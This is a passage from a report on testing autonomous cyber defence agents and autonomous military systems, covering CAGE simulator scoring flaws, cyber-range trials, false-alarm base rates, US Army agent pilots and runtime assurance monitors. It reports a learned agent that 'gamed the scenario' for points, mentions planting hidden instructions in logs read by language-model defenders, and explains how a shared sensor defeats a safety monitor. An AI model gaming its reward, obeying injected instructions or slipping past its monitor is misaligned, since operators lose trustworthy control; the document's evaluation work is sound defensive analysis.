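The defender loses 10 points for each step that the attacker holds the operational server, and the paper concludes from these scores that "on average" the attacker never captures it. But the average could be this low even with rare disasters, which would matter to a commander. If the attacker held the server for 50 steps in five of the 1,000 games, the 2,500 points lost would add only 2.5 to the average, well within the 8.09. The third policy may also struggle against unfamiliar attackers, because it can choose only between two specialists. *Automated Cyber Defence* points out that the simulator contained few types of attack from which an agent could learn to generalise.

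In the fourth challenge, five agents defend separate parts of a larger network with limited communication and a shared score. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) added language models to the teams, but most later work uses two reinforcement learning defenders for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP, which represents the network as a graph of machines, files and connections, has a published score of −193.68. The hierarchical H-MARL Expert has a published score of −129.53.

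Rice and colleagues reproduced both scores closely and then examined what went into them. The simulator deducts a point each time an agent orders a machine restored, a penalty that the challenge's reward tables don't list. This penalty made up 41.4% of KEEP's loss. If an agent is still busy with an earlier action, the simulator silently discards the new order but still deducts the point. Chance also changed the same KEEP policy's score by up to 14.9 points between two runs on the same simulated networks, while 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard.

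The audit also found that a defender can restore the right machines more often and still score worse. By KEEP's own criterion, 45.6% of its restorations were correct, compared with 65.2% for a set of hand-written rules. Yet the rules scored 333 points worse when they sent orders without waiting for busy agents, almost entirely because of the scoring penalty. A validator who had only the total score would reject the rules because of a quirk of the scoring that no real network has.

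### British research

Britain's main programme in this field is Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), which the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funds. According to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, the work is split between two contractors: Frazer-Nash leads the development of the agents, and QinetiQ provides the test environments and evaluates the results. This separation avoids the problem in SABER, where the same team carries out the attacks and measures the damage.

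QinetiQ developed a six-phase blueprint for testing autonomous cyber defence on military platforms. Its article *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* says the company tried the blueprint on agents trained by a third party. The evaluators list the main risks, gather evidence to reduce the uncertainty about each, and repeat the cycle after developers change the agent. The programme has also covered ships' control systems (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*, 2024) and autonomous vehicles. Frazer-Nash (2025) announced what it called a world-first demonstration in a representative military industrial system.

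Slides from the 2024 Black Hat security conference report a result from the programme in which a learned agent outscored one with fixed rules "but gamed the scenario". This means it collected points in a way the designers did not intend. For example, an agent that earned points for every machine free of intruders could switch them all off. Faults in a simulator can also mislead an agent, and the programme funded *CybORG++* (2024), which includes a debugged version of the simulator for the second CAGE challenge. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that agents which learn from such faults may do very well in the simulator and behave unpredictably outside it. It adds that an agent trained without simulated ordinary users may stop attacks but badly disrupt normal traffic.

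Farmer and Foster say that autonomous defence is feasible on "real" representative networks (their quotation marks), although these networks are still copies.

### From the simulator to a cyber range

Nyberg and colleagues tested whether defensive agents trained in a simulator also work on a realistic network. Their virtual network had 37 machines and handled aircraft maintenance, spare parts and salaries. The earlier tests they found on realistic networks used fewer than ten machines. An automated red team called Lore attacked for two hours at a time from a machine that the agents could neither monitor nor switch off. In its "guided" setting, Lore took the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly and had more techniques.

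Over 134 runs, the team compared two learned agents against a fixed rule that reacted to every alert and against doing nothing. One agent had trained on clean data and the other with 1% of alerts false and 1% missing. Five people experienced in analysing logs also did the task. The table shows average costs while simulated staff worked on the network.

| Defender | Guided: attack | Guided: defence | Guided: total | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: defence | Exploratory: total |
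|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned, clean training | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learned, noisy training | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

All the agents greatly reduced the damage from the attack, so they would have scored well on a test that counted only attacks stopped. But against the guided attacker, the penalties for their own actions made every agent worse than doing nothing. The agent trained on clean data did worse overall than the fixed rule. Training an agent with false and missing alerts cut its penalties for defensive actions by more than half, making it the only one to do better than doing nothing against the exploratory attacker. Its results still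 varied widely, and in some runs it let the attacker into the staff computers.

Human defenders did best against the exploratory attacker but about as well as doing nothing against the guided one, though only five people took part. They caused far less disruption because they were better at recognising false alerts. Adding simulated staff raised the three automated defenders' costs against the guided attacker by 80% to 109%, mainly because the staff's ordinary work set off alerts.

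The ranking also depends on the ratings. Against the guided attacker, the better learned agent prevented 2,883 − 1,655 = 1,228 points of damage and caused 4,157 points of disruption. It would have been worth using if each point of damage had mattered at least 3.4 times as much as a point of disruption. That might be true of a server holding the identities of spies abroad, but probably not of one holding payroll records. Testers therefore need the mission's owner to set the ratings before the test.

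Agents have also moved from simulation to real hardware. Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in a simple simulation and found the approach viable for a real uncrewed ground vehicle (*Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*). When an agent does worse after such a move, testers have to find out why. *ARENA* (2026) proposes a cyber range on which they can independently change the attacker, the network, the agent's software and the checks on its behaviour. For instance, if the agent fails only when the network changes, retraining it against more attackers is unlikely to help.

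### Unfamiliar attackers and false evidence

Rice and colleagues tested the two CAGE 4 defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, against an attacker they called Wrecker. Wrecker has the same actions as the standard attacker but gains full control of machines sooner, returns to those it already holds, and spends more of its time doing damage. KEEP's loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL's from 136 to 843, about six times as much in both cases.

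Part of that rise comes from Wrecker's focus on the actions that lose a defender the most points, which would probably hurt any defender more. To separate this from the effect of unfamiliarity, testers could train a copy of KEEP against Wrecker. If the copy lost 900 points, most of the increase would come from Wrecker being more destructive, and if it lost 300, most would come from KEEP's lack of practice against it. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) varies the problem more broadly by changing the attackers' goals, their knowledge of the network, and the network's size.

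Scripted attackers also seem outdated now that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest cyber range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026). Defensive software trained only against attackers that act on fixed probabilities has never faced one that changes its plan after each response.

Such an attacker could also manipulate the alerts by avoiding them, disabling the program that reports them, or triggering false ones. For example, an intruder who controls one unimportant machine could use it to make failed connections to a mission-planning server. If the agent mistakes these for the start of a break-in and isolates the server, the intruder has put the server out of action without getting into it. If the agent uses a language model, the intruder can also plant hidden instructions in the logs, as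 described earlier.

The Swedish test came close to this situation by accident. The exploratory attacker set off alerts by trying to reach staff computers that it could not capture, and the agents could do little except block connections, which caused disruption. Nyberg and colleagues did not test an attacker that set off such alerts deliberately. A validator could add one and measure how much disruption each false alert causes and whether the agent ever stops reacting.

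### Why most automatic actions would hit harmless events

False alarms do so much damage because attacks are rare. Take a network with a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 correct alarms and 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is

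P(malicious | alarm) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

If an agent acts on every alarm, about 99% of its actions respond to harmless events, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of all events correctly. Catching more attacks would hardly help, because even a perfect detection rate would add only 0.1 correct alarms a day. To make half the actions correct, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

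One way to do this is to require a second check before the agent acts. If the second check confirms 90% of real attacks and only 1% of false alarms, the agent acts on 8.9 attacks and 10 harmless events a day, so 47% of its actions are correct. However, it now misses 11% of attacks instead of 1%. These figures also depend on the two checks making independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same logs.

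Another way is to have a person check each alarm. At five minutes per alarm, 1,010 alarms would take one analyst 84 hours, or more than ten full working days. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that in a British government trial, AI agents searching software for flaws also produced possible findings far faster than people could check them.

### What a validator has to measure

Whether a false alarm matters depends on what the agent does about it. Let p be the chance that an alarm is correct, B the harm that the action prevents if it is, and D the disruption that the action causes if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average only if

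pB > (1 − p)D.

In the example, B has to be at least 101 times D. A two-minute firewall block might meet that condition, but wiping and reinstalling a machine probably would not. The validator therefore has to judge each type of action separately and cannot approve an agent on its detector's accuracy alone.

Recovery time matters as much as the number of mistakes. The average number of machines out of service is the rate of mistaken actions multiplied by the length of each outage. With 1,000 mistakes a day, an average of 28 machines are down if each outage lasts 40 minutes, and 1.4 if it lasts two minutes. The agents in the Swedish test had no command to switch a machine back on. Under that test's scoring, the penalty for mistakenly switching off a machine with an availability rating of 4 at the start of a two-hour run was 960 points. Undoing the mistake after five minutes would have reduced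 the penalty to 40.

Testers should check separately whether the agent's actions can be reversed, because an "undo" command may not restore everything. Removing a firewall rule is simple, but restoring a machine erases unsaved work and may erase traces that investigators need. Testers can record the state of the network, let the agent act, reverse the action and compare the result with the record. They should repeat the test with other software making changes before the reversal, since undoing an old command could then remove a newer setting that someone needs.

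The number of machines a defensive agent isolates is a poor measure of how much it disrupts a mission. If 100 planning computers depend on one login server, isolating one of the computers removes 1% of the staff's capacity, while isolating the server removes all of it. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, head of the agency that runs the US military's networks, warned of such knock-on effects from automatic configuration changes in Harper's *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (2026). He wants to standardise the networks first so that the effects are easier to control. Testers can measure disruption directly by giving the blue team a task, such as producing a flight plan by a deadline, and recording whether it finishes on time with and without the agent. A simple trusted monitor could also block the agent from acting on the login server, an approach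 known as runtime assurance.

### Checking an automatic patch

Testers can examine a software repair more thoroughly than some other defensive actions, because they can run the program before and after the change. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams built systems that found and repaired flaws without human help. The final, in August 2025, covered 54 million lines of code with 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43 (68% of those planted and 80% of those found). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the code.

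A patch has to fix the flaw and keep the program working, and each requirement needs its own check. Suppose a radio program reserves 64 bytes of memory for a sender's name but never checks the name's length. A 200-byte name would overwrite the neighbouring memory and crash the program. The table compares three possible patches.

| Patch | 200-byte name | Other names that are too long | Normal messages |
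|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every message | Safe | Safe | Fails |
| Reject names of exactly 200 bytes | Safe | Crashes | Works |
| Check the length before copying the name | Safe | Safe | Works |

All three patches stop the original crash. Running the program's ordinary tests rules out the first, and trying variations of the attack rules out the second. Neither check is complete, because ordinary tests cover only the functions someone thought to test. If each of 43 patches had a 2% chance of breaking something that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such fault would be 58%. Armed forces would therefore need a quick way to remove a patch, and might first install each patch on a few machines.

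DARPA's scoring rewarded speed and accuracy, but its summary of the results does not include the number of patches that fixed a flaw but broke the program. A validator would need that number to decide whether such a system may install patches without approval.

### The US Army's plans

In April 2026, the US Army brought technology companies to the Pentagon to discuss how to respond if an enemy launched thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, as saying afterwards that the Army was at a "very nascent stage" in working out how to defend its own AI. The participants also discussed ways to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents, which an enemy could also use against the Army's agents.

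The exercise led to Project Griffin, a pilot programme for agents that take in data from the Army's network sensors and respond to intruders. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* describes the Army's request to industry, which reflects several of the problems above. The system's possible actions range from temporary firewall blocks to patching, and administrators must be able to set the confidence threshold for each level of response. The system must also keep a complete record of its actions and include an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending higher-level actions within seconds.

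Testers can measure each of these features. For the kill switch, they can count the actions the system completes after someone presses it. An agent that isolates 20 machines a second would cut off 100 more if the switch took five seconds to work. For the confidence setting, they can check whether alarms stated with 90% confidence are correct nine times out of ten, first on normal traffic and then while a red team produces false alerts.

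Army officials worry that the agents will give attackers new ways in. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," said Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products. The concern is reasonable because a defending agent needs permission to block traffic and change settings on many machines, and an intruder who took control of it would gain the same permissions. Any shutdowns the intruder caused might at first look like normal defence. A red team should therefore attack the agent's login details, software and incoming data as well as the network it protects.

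More than 100 companies responded, and in October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a $2.6 million pilot, as Harper reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (2026). The announcement included no test results.

Army Cyber Command also builds its own agents. Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people set up in April 2026, trains each agent for a specific job, such as analysing individual machines. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the US Defense Department's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. The agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated practice environment, and people check and retrain them before letting them into the Army's part of the network. Eubank said in October that none had "strayed" (*ARCYBER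 expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). This is reassuring about agents under close supervision, but it is little evidence of how they would behave without it or under attack.

For now, a person oversees all of the work done by US Army Cyber Command's agents. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board within the command decides which tasks an agent may eventually do alone. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) had recommended setting thresholds for authorising such agents. In the remarks Ceder reports, Eubank did not say what error rate an agent must achieve or how long its trial must last.

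The Army has published one performance figure for a related system, Panoptic Junction, which works out where a network is most vulnerable and directs monitoring there. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025) reports that the prototype had an 87% success rate in detecting malicious activity. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that in August 2026 the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, asked how to let the system act on what it finds. The 87% figure is not enough to answer that question, because it comes without a false-alarm rate. If Panoptic Junction caught 87% of the ten malicious events in the earlier example and wrongly flagged one harmless event in a million, about 90% of its automatic actions would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, fewer than 1% would be correct.

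## Validating jammers, counter-drone systems and vehicles that respond on their own

A defensive agent on a network can often undo a mistake, for instance by removing a firewall rule, but a counter-drone system cannot undo shooting down a friendly helicopter. Before testing a system that acts in the physical world, validators therefore have to decide what may trigger it, what it may do, how fast it must act and which mistakes matter most. The table lists these decisions for three systems, with illustrative figures.

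| | Adaptive jammer | Counter-drone system | Uncrewed ground vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A radar signal that is not in its library | An aircraft approaching a protected area | Two sensors that disagree by more than a set amount |
| **Permitted actions** | Choose a waveform, frequency and power within set limits | Watch, warn, jam or launch an interceptor | Ignore a sensor, slow down or stop |
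| **Time limit** | Milliseconds | 20 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| **Worst error** | Jams friendly radios or an airliner's navigation | Brings down a friendly or civilian aircraft | Trusts the false sensor and hits someone |
| **Pass measure** | Radar loses its target in 80% of runs, with no emissions on protected frequencies | Stops 90% of hostile drones and engages fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless aircraft | No collisions, and journeys under attack take at most 20% longer |

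The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends a hazard analysis that covers four ways an action can be unsafe. The system may fail to take it, take it when it shouldn't, take it at the wrong moment, or continue it too long or not long enough. A jammer, for example, may let an attacking drone through, crash a friendly one, start only after a drone has dropped its bomb, or run too long and block the troops' own radios. A trial with only hostile drones cannot show whether the system would jam a friendly one.

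Testers need many trials to show that an error is rare. To show with 95% confidence that a counter-drone system engages fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless aircraft, they would need about 3,000 harmless approaches with no false engagements.

### An adaptive jammer

An adaptive jammer learns which kind of jamming works against an unfamiliar signal. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that such systems are expected to act within milliseconds or microseconds, which is too fast for a person to approve each choice. A commander can only set limits in advance on the frequencies, power, area and duration.

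Recorded radar signals are not enough to test a jammer that responds on its own, because they continue unchanged when the jamming starts. A real radar may switch to another frequency or waveform, and the jammer then has to respond. DARPA's Digital Radio Frequency Battlespace Emulator is meant to help by providing a virtual radio environment in which several radars and jammers can interact in real time. It is designed to work with delays of microseconds. Longer delays could spoil a test by changing how far away a radar target appears.

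A jammer in battle has to estimate whether its jamming worked because it cannot see the radar's screen. Testers can see the screen, so they can check that estimate. Suppose the jammer rates 80 of 100 attempts as successful, but the radar lost its target in only 50 of those 80. The jammer would then count 30 failures as successes and learn to repeat the methods it used in them. The radar crew should also try to mislead the jammer, for example by changing frequency as if the jamming had worked while they continue to track the target.

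Testers need to measure interference with friendly systems separately. Transmitters leak some power outside their chosen band, so testers have to record what the antenna emits as well as the software's commands. They also need friendly radios operating nearby, because a test on an empty range cannot show whether the jammer disrupts them.

There is little public evidence of how well learning-based electronic warfare performs. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes a $6.4 million US Air Force contract with Southwest Research Institute for algorithms that identify unknown radar signals, and work at Northrop Grumman on detecting signals barely stronger than the background noise. The magazine gives no success rate, response time or rate of interference with friendly systems for either project. The measured results described earlier, such as those of Xing and colleagues, came from simulation.

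### Twenty seconds to stop a drone

A drone that flies at 30 metres per second and comes into sensor range 600 metres from its target arrives in 20 seconds. Suppose the defence takes 2 seconds to confirm the detection, 3 to classify the drone, 8 for a person to approve a response and 4 for the response to take effect. The total is 17 seconds, which leaves 3 to spare. If the attacker delays classification by 4 seconds, the response takes effect one second after the drone arrives.

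| Stage | Normal: time elapsed | Normal: distance left | Delayed: time elapsed | Delayed: distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 s | 540 m | 2 s | 540 m |
| Classification | 5 s | 450 m | 9 s | 330 m |
| Approval | 13 s | 210 m | 17 s | 90 m |
| Effect | 17 s | 90 m | 21 s | None, the drone has arrived |

An attacker can cause this delay by keeping the software's confidence below its threshold for a few seconds, perhaps with an unusual flight path or a confusing radio signal, even if the software never mistakes the drone for a bird. A test that records only whether the final label was correct would count this as a success for the defence.

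Average times can also mislead. If the approval time has a standard deviation of 3 seconds and each of the other stages has a standard deviation of 1 second, the standard deviation of the total is about 3.5 seconds. Assuming a normal distribution and independent stages, the defence would miss the deadline about 19% of the time even without deception. Testers should therefore report the share of drones stopped in time.

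A second drone causes a similar problem. If two arrive together and one operator takes 8 seconds to approve each response, the second approval comes after 21 seconds. The attacker can therefore defeat the defence by sending two ordinary drones instead of a deceptive one.

The defender can gain time by detecting drones farther away. Every extra 30 metres adds a second, so 120 metres would make up for the 4-second delay. The operator could also start reviewing the track while the software is still classifying it. The review would then end after 10 seconds and the response after 14, even with the delay. However, the operator would have to examine every track, including birds and hobby drones, and would make part of the judgement without the software's label.

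### The cost of removing human approval

Removing approval would save 8 seconds, enough to beat both the deception and the second drone. This creates strong pressure to let the system act alone, whether or not the law and policy on autonomous weapons allow it.

The harm depends on how many harmless aircraft fly nearby. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 tracks are hostile, and the software labels 95% of the hostile ones and 2% of the harmless ones as hostile. An operator corrects 90% of the software's false alarms but also wrongly rejects 5% of real threats. If every response that starts in time works, the results are as follows.

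| Per 1,000 tracks | Hostile drones stopped | Harmless aircraft engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, no deception | 18 | 2 |
| Approval, every attacker delays classification by 4 s | 0 | 2 |
| No approval, with or without the delay | 19 | 20 |

When no attacker delays classification, removing approval stops about one more hostile drone but engages about 18 more harmless aircraft. That is worthwhile only if letting a hostile drone through causes more than 18 times as much harm as a false engagement. When every attacker delays classification, the two harms need only be about equal. The case for removing approval therefore depends heavily on how often enemies will use such deception, which a test cannot establish. Neither version meets the earlier table's limit of 1 in 1,000.

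The example assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's. If the operator sees only the software's label and a blurred picture, the review may catch far fewer false alarms. The Department of Defense therefore advises that, where a person must approve actions, tests should focus on the interface and whether it communicates the system's recommendations effectively.

The harm from a mistaken response also depends on its type. An interceptor that hits the wrong aircraft may scatter debris over a town. Jamming may only force a hobby drone to land, but it can also disrupt friendly drones and radios for kilometres around. A commander could let the system warn or track on its own but require approval for jamming and interceptors. Testers would then have to check each permission separately, including what the system does if nobody answers in time. An enemy who overloads the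 operator can provoke false engagements if the system fires by default, or get attackers through if it waits.

### A vehicle with a false sensor reading

The ground vehicle's braking distance limits how long it has to determine whether an obstacle is real. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 16.7 metres to stop. If it can detect an obstacle 30 metres ahead, it can travel 13.3 metres, or for 1.3 seconds, before it must brake.

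Stopping is not always safe for a vehicle under attack, because the enemy may want it to stop. The mirrors described earlier could halt a convoy in front of waiting artillery. Most drones cannot stop in the air until an attack ends, and a drone that responds to suspected spoofing by flying home still needs a reliable position fix to find its way.

False alarms can also make a mission fail when there is no attack. A vehicle that drives 40 kilometres at 10 metres per second takes about 67 minutes. If it compares its sensors ten times a second, it makes 40,000 comparisons, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would stop it four times. At five minutes per stop, the journey would take 30% longer, which exceeds the 20% limit in the table. Testers therefore need to run long drives without attacks as well as tests with them.

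For early tests, the Department of Defense recommends surrogates, which are well-understood stand-ins for the real vehicle or aircraft. A team might test its software in a simulation, then on a small, cheap drone, and then on the X-62A, a modified fighter jet, before installing it on the intended aircraft. Surrogates help find dangerous decisions early, but a sensor attack that fails on a surrogate may still work on the final aircraft if the two have different cameras.

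### Runtime assurance and its weak point

Testers cannot examine every situation in which an AI might act dangerously. Runtime assurance limits the damage by adding a simple, trusted monitor that can override the complex controller. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper", meaning that the same input always produces the same response. For the ground vehicle, it could work like this:

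1. Engineers define a safety boundary, in this case the shortest acceptable distance to an obstacle.
2. The AI controller proposes a speed and direction.
3. The monitor uses sensor data to predict whether the proposal would take the vehicle across the boundary.
4. If not, the monitor passes the command to the wheels.
5. If so, it discards the command and hands control to a simple backup, which brakes.
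6. The monitor records the event and returns control to the AI only when set conditions are met.

The boundary could be

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m,

where v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration and m a safety margin. With a speed of 10 m/s, a delay of half a second, a deceleration of 3 m/s² and a margin of 3 metres, d is 24.7 metres. The monitor doesn't need to know why the AI wants to keep driving. It needs only the speed and the distance, and engineers can check a rule this simple far more thoroughly than a neural network.

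The weak point is the source of the distance measurement. Suppose the controller and the monitor share a lidar, and an attacker's laser hides a wall until the vehicle is 15 metres away. Neither system detects the wall before then, so the controller continues and the monitor allows it. When the wall appears, the vehicle travels 5 metres before the brakes act, then has 10 metres to slow down. It hits the wall at about 23 km/h, although the monitor has followed its rule exactly.

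Giving the monitor its own sensor reduces this risk. If an attack fools the lidar on 30% of passes and would independently fool a radar on 10%, it gets through on 30% of passes when the monitor shares the lidar, but on only 3% when the monitor has its own radar. However, the separate sensor adds its own false alarms, and an enemy who knows about it can attack both sensors.

Some limits need no outside sensor. A filter in the jammer's hardware can block a protected frequency regardless of software commands, and a mechanical stop can keep a gun from pointing at friendly positions. But a rule that forbids jamming within 10 kilometres of an airport depends on the jammer's estimate of its own position, which an enemy may be able to spoof.

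The guidebook notes that runtime assurance can counter corrupted code and verify commands. It lists added complexity, extra computing and the difficulty of defining the boundary as drawbacks, but not the danger of the monitor sharing a sensor with the system it checks. Test teams should attack the shared sensor and check whether the monitor still intervenes.

The backup also needs testing. The Department of Defense cites a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which experts analysed an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required airworthiness and safety reviews, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The issues included inadequate protection of the aircraft's flight limits, unclear handovers between the AI and people, and a safety manoeuvre for those handovers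 that might be unsafe.

### Adversarial tests, internal records and simulated aircraft

The guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated enemies, some driven by AI, look for weaknesses and adapt as they learn about the system. For the counter-drone system, such an enemy could vary a drone's route and signals until it found a combination that delayed classification by more than 3 seconds. The guidebook warns that assumptions about the enemy may not match real threats. For example, an AI opponent that is allowed to change only the route would never discover that sending two drones helps.

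The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. Testers can greatly reduce the number of runs they need by searching for the boundary between success and failure. Automated tools can search a simulation for places where a small change in the input causes a large change in behaviour, and testers can then use their few live flights to test those conditions. The method works only if the simulation represents the sensors well.

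When the system fails, testers need to know why. Cognitive instrumentation means recording what happens inside the system, such as the objects it detected, its confidence in each label, the options it evaluated and the time each step took. Suppose an interceptor launches after 21 seconds in each of two test runs. The records might show that in the first run the software switched between the labels "bird" and "drone" for 7 seconds, and that in the second the operator took 12 seconds to approve the launch. The two runs look the same from outside, but the developer would improve the classifier after the first and the display after the second.

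The guidebook says these records can help distinguish coding errors from poor algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors, but that they may not explain the output of an AI component. Recording also costs money and can produce more data than a team can handle. Developers have to build in much of the recording early, so a buyer who wants these records should ask for them in the contract.

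Mixed trials combine live, virtual and constructive parts. Live parts are real equipment in a real place, virtual parts are simulations that usually involve people, and constructive parts are computer models. A team might use a real radar, a real operator and one real drone, then add 30 computer-generated drones and a friendly helicopter flown by a pilot in a simulator. If the system fires at the helicopter, nobody gets hurt. Simulated approaches also cost far less to repeat than real helicopter flights, which makes it more feasible to test the system on 3,000 harmless tracks.

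The Department of Defense suggests starting mostly with computer models and adding simulators and real equipment as the system matures. Testers also have to decide where the artificial aircraft enter the system. If they appear as finished tracks in the command software, they bypass the radar and its classifier, so the test does not cover attacks on either. Feeding artificial radar echoes into the receiver would test more of the chain, but the echoes are harder to make realistic.

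### Falcon Peak and other counter-drone trials

The US military's Northern Command, which is responsible for homeland defence, ran the fourth of its Falcon Peak counter-drone exercises in 2026. The month-long exercise, Falcon Peak 26.2, ended in September at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) describes three lanes: drones that intercept other drones, shotgun-based weapons, and sensors. At least 20 vendors took part, with 15 to 30 opportunities to intercept drones.

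It is unclear whether that number applies to each vendor or to the whole exercise. If a vendor stopped 30 drones out of 30, its true success rate could still be as low as 90%, at the 95% confidence level. With 15 out of 15, it could be as low as 82%. If all the vendors shared the 30 opportunities, the trial could hardly rank them.

Vendors had to feed their data into a common baseline, Lattice, which is command software from the American company Anduril. This made products easier to compare and showed whether they could work together. But a poor result might reflect a bad connection to Lattice. If many units adopt Lattice, an attack on it could also affect all of them.

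The desert was also an easier setting than many that a defender would face. Vincent (2026) reports in *Northcom's next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area* that Brigadier General Jason Rueschhoff, Northern Command's director of operations, said the site had few buildings, facilities or radars around it to cause interference. The next exercise will be in a city, where he expects collateral damage to be a major concern. None of the three lanes was for jamming, and the public accounts describe no attempt to deceive the systems' AI, so even a perfect score would leave the delayed-classification attack untested.

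Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Army-led body that coordinates US counter-drone work, issued common test standards in March 2026 and later published the full unclassified version, according to the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria to Inform Future Demonstrations*. The standards require every evaluation to record the same core performance data (ExecutiveGov, *JIATF-401 Adopts Standard Testing Guidelines for Counter-Drone Tech*). Testers first applied them at Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise in Lithuania, the Department of War reports. In November, five US federal departments agreed on a wider approach to counter-drone operations that includes a process for evaluating technology before deployment (Singsit, 2026, *US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats*).

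The task force stores the results centrally, and AI agents help staff compare products. *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said he could ask for a radar within a certain price and range and get a ranking based on tests from the last ten years. Tests from before March 2026 did not follow the common standards, so a ranking that includes them may compare figures measured in different ways. Ross acknowledged that the tool is "only as good as the data that goes into it". He expected to make purchasing decisions within days. The task force planned to share the results with the armed services and other federal bodies, but no vendor's scores were public by December 2026.

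Other public claims are harder to assess. Task Force 401 evaluated a system called SkyValor at Yuma, where it showed it could detect, track, identify and defeat small drones, according to UAS Magazine's *JIATF-401 validates next-generation counter-drone technology at Yuma*. That doesn't establish how often it succeeds, since the same description would fit a system that stopped one drone in ten. DroneShield itself says its software detects uncatalogued drones, but a buyer would want to know how many it misses and how often it reports a drone that isn't there.

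Results from real operations can mislead too. Officials said in CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026) that a laser brought down 11 drones near the Mexican border in less than two weeks, while drone activity there fell by 75%. The 11 drones show that the laser can work outside a test range, but calculating its success rate would require the number of attempts. Activity may have fallen because of the laser or because the drones' operators moved to another part of the border. Comparing the area with similar stretches that had no laser would help to separate the two explanations.

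### Systems that keep learning after the test

A jammer that continues to learn in the field may behave differently from the version that passed its tests. The Department of Defense warns that test results for such a system provide only "a snapshot" of its performance. The department gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross brown ground.

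The learning rule given earlier for jammers shows how quickly a test can go out of date. Each time the jammer tries an action in a certain situation, it replaces a fraction α of its old estimate with new experience. After n attempts, the estimate it had during the test keeps a direct weight of

(1 − α)ⁿ.

If α is 0.05, that weight is 8% after 50 attempts. Most of the estimate then comes from field experience, which the enemy can influence by faking signs of success.

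Learning can also go wrong without enemy interference. A model's performance may drift as it adapts to everyday conditions. New experience may also overwrite nearly everything the model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to the guidebook, rare but important situations are especially at risk. A counter-drone system that encounters only hobby drones for six months could become worse at recognising an attack.

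The simplest remedy is to stop the system from learning during missions. Developers can collect its data, retrain it at a base and test the new version before release. This ensures that the deployed version has been tested, but an adaptive jammer then loses much of its purpose, which is to respond to a new radar at once. The Department of Defense also notes that systems that can learn could have significant advantages over static ones that respond predictably to enemy actions.

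If the system does learn in the field, testers can run it through a fixed set of scenarios after each mission and restore the tested version if its results fall too far. They should compare its results with those of the tested version, because comparing each version only with the previous one would miss gradual change. If the check allows a drop of 1 percentage point from one day to the next, a system could lose 30 points in a month without ever failing it. The guidebook also recommends continuous monitoring and regular red-team attacks after a system enters service.

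Developers can also let the controller learn while keeping the runtime monitor fixed. Earlier tests of the monitor then remain valid, as long as its sensors and the vehicle's brakes have not changed. Those tests show only that the monitor can still prevent certain kinds of harm. After learning, a jammer may obey every frequency limit but fail to jam the signals it should, so testers still have to measure how well it jams.

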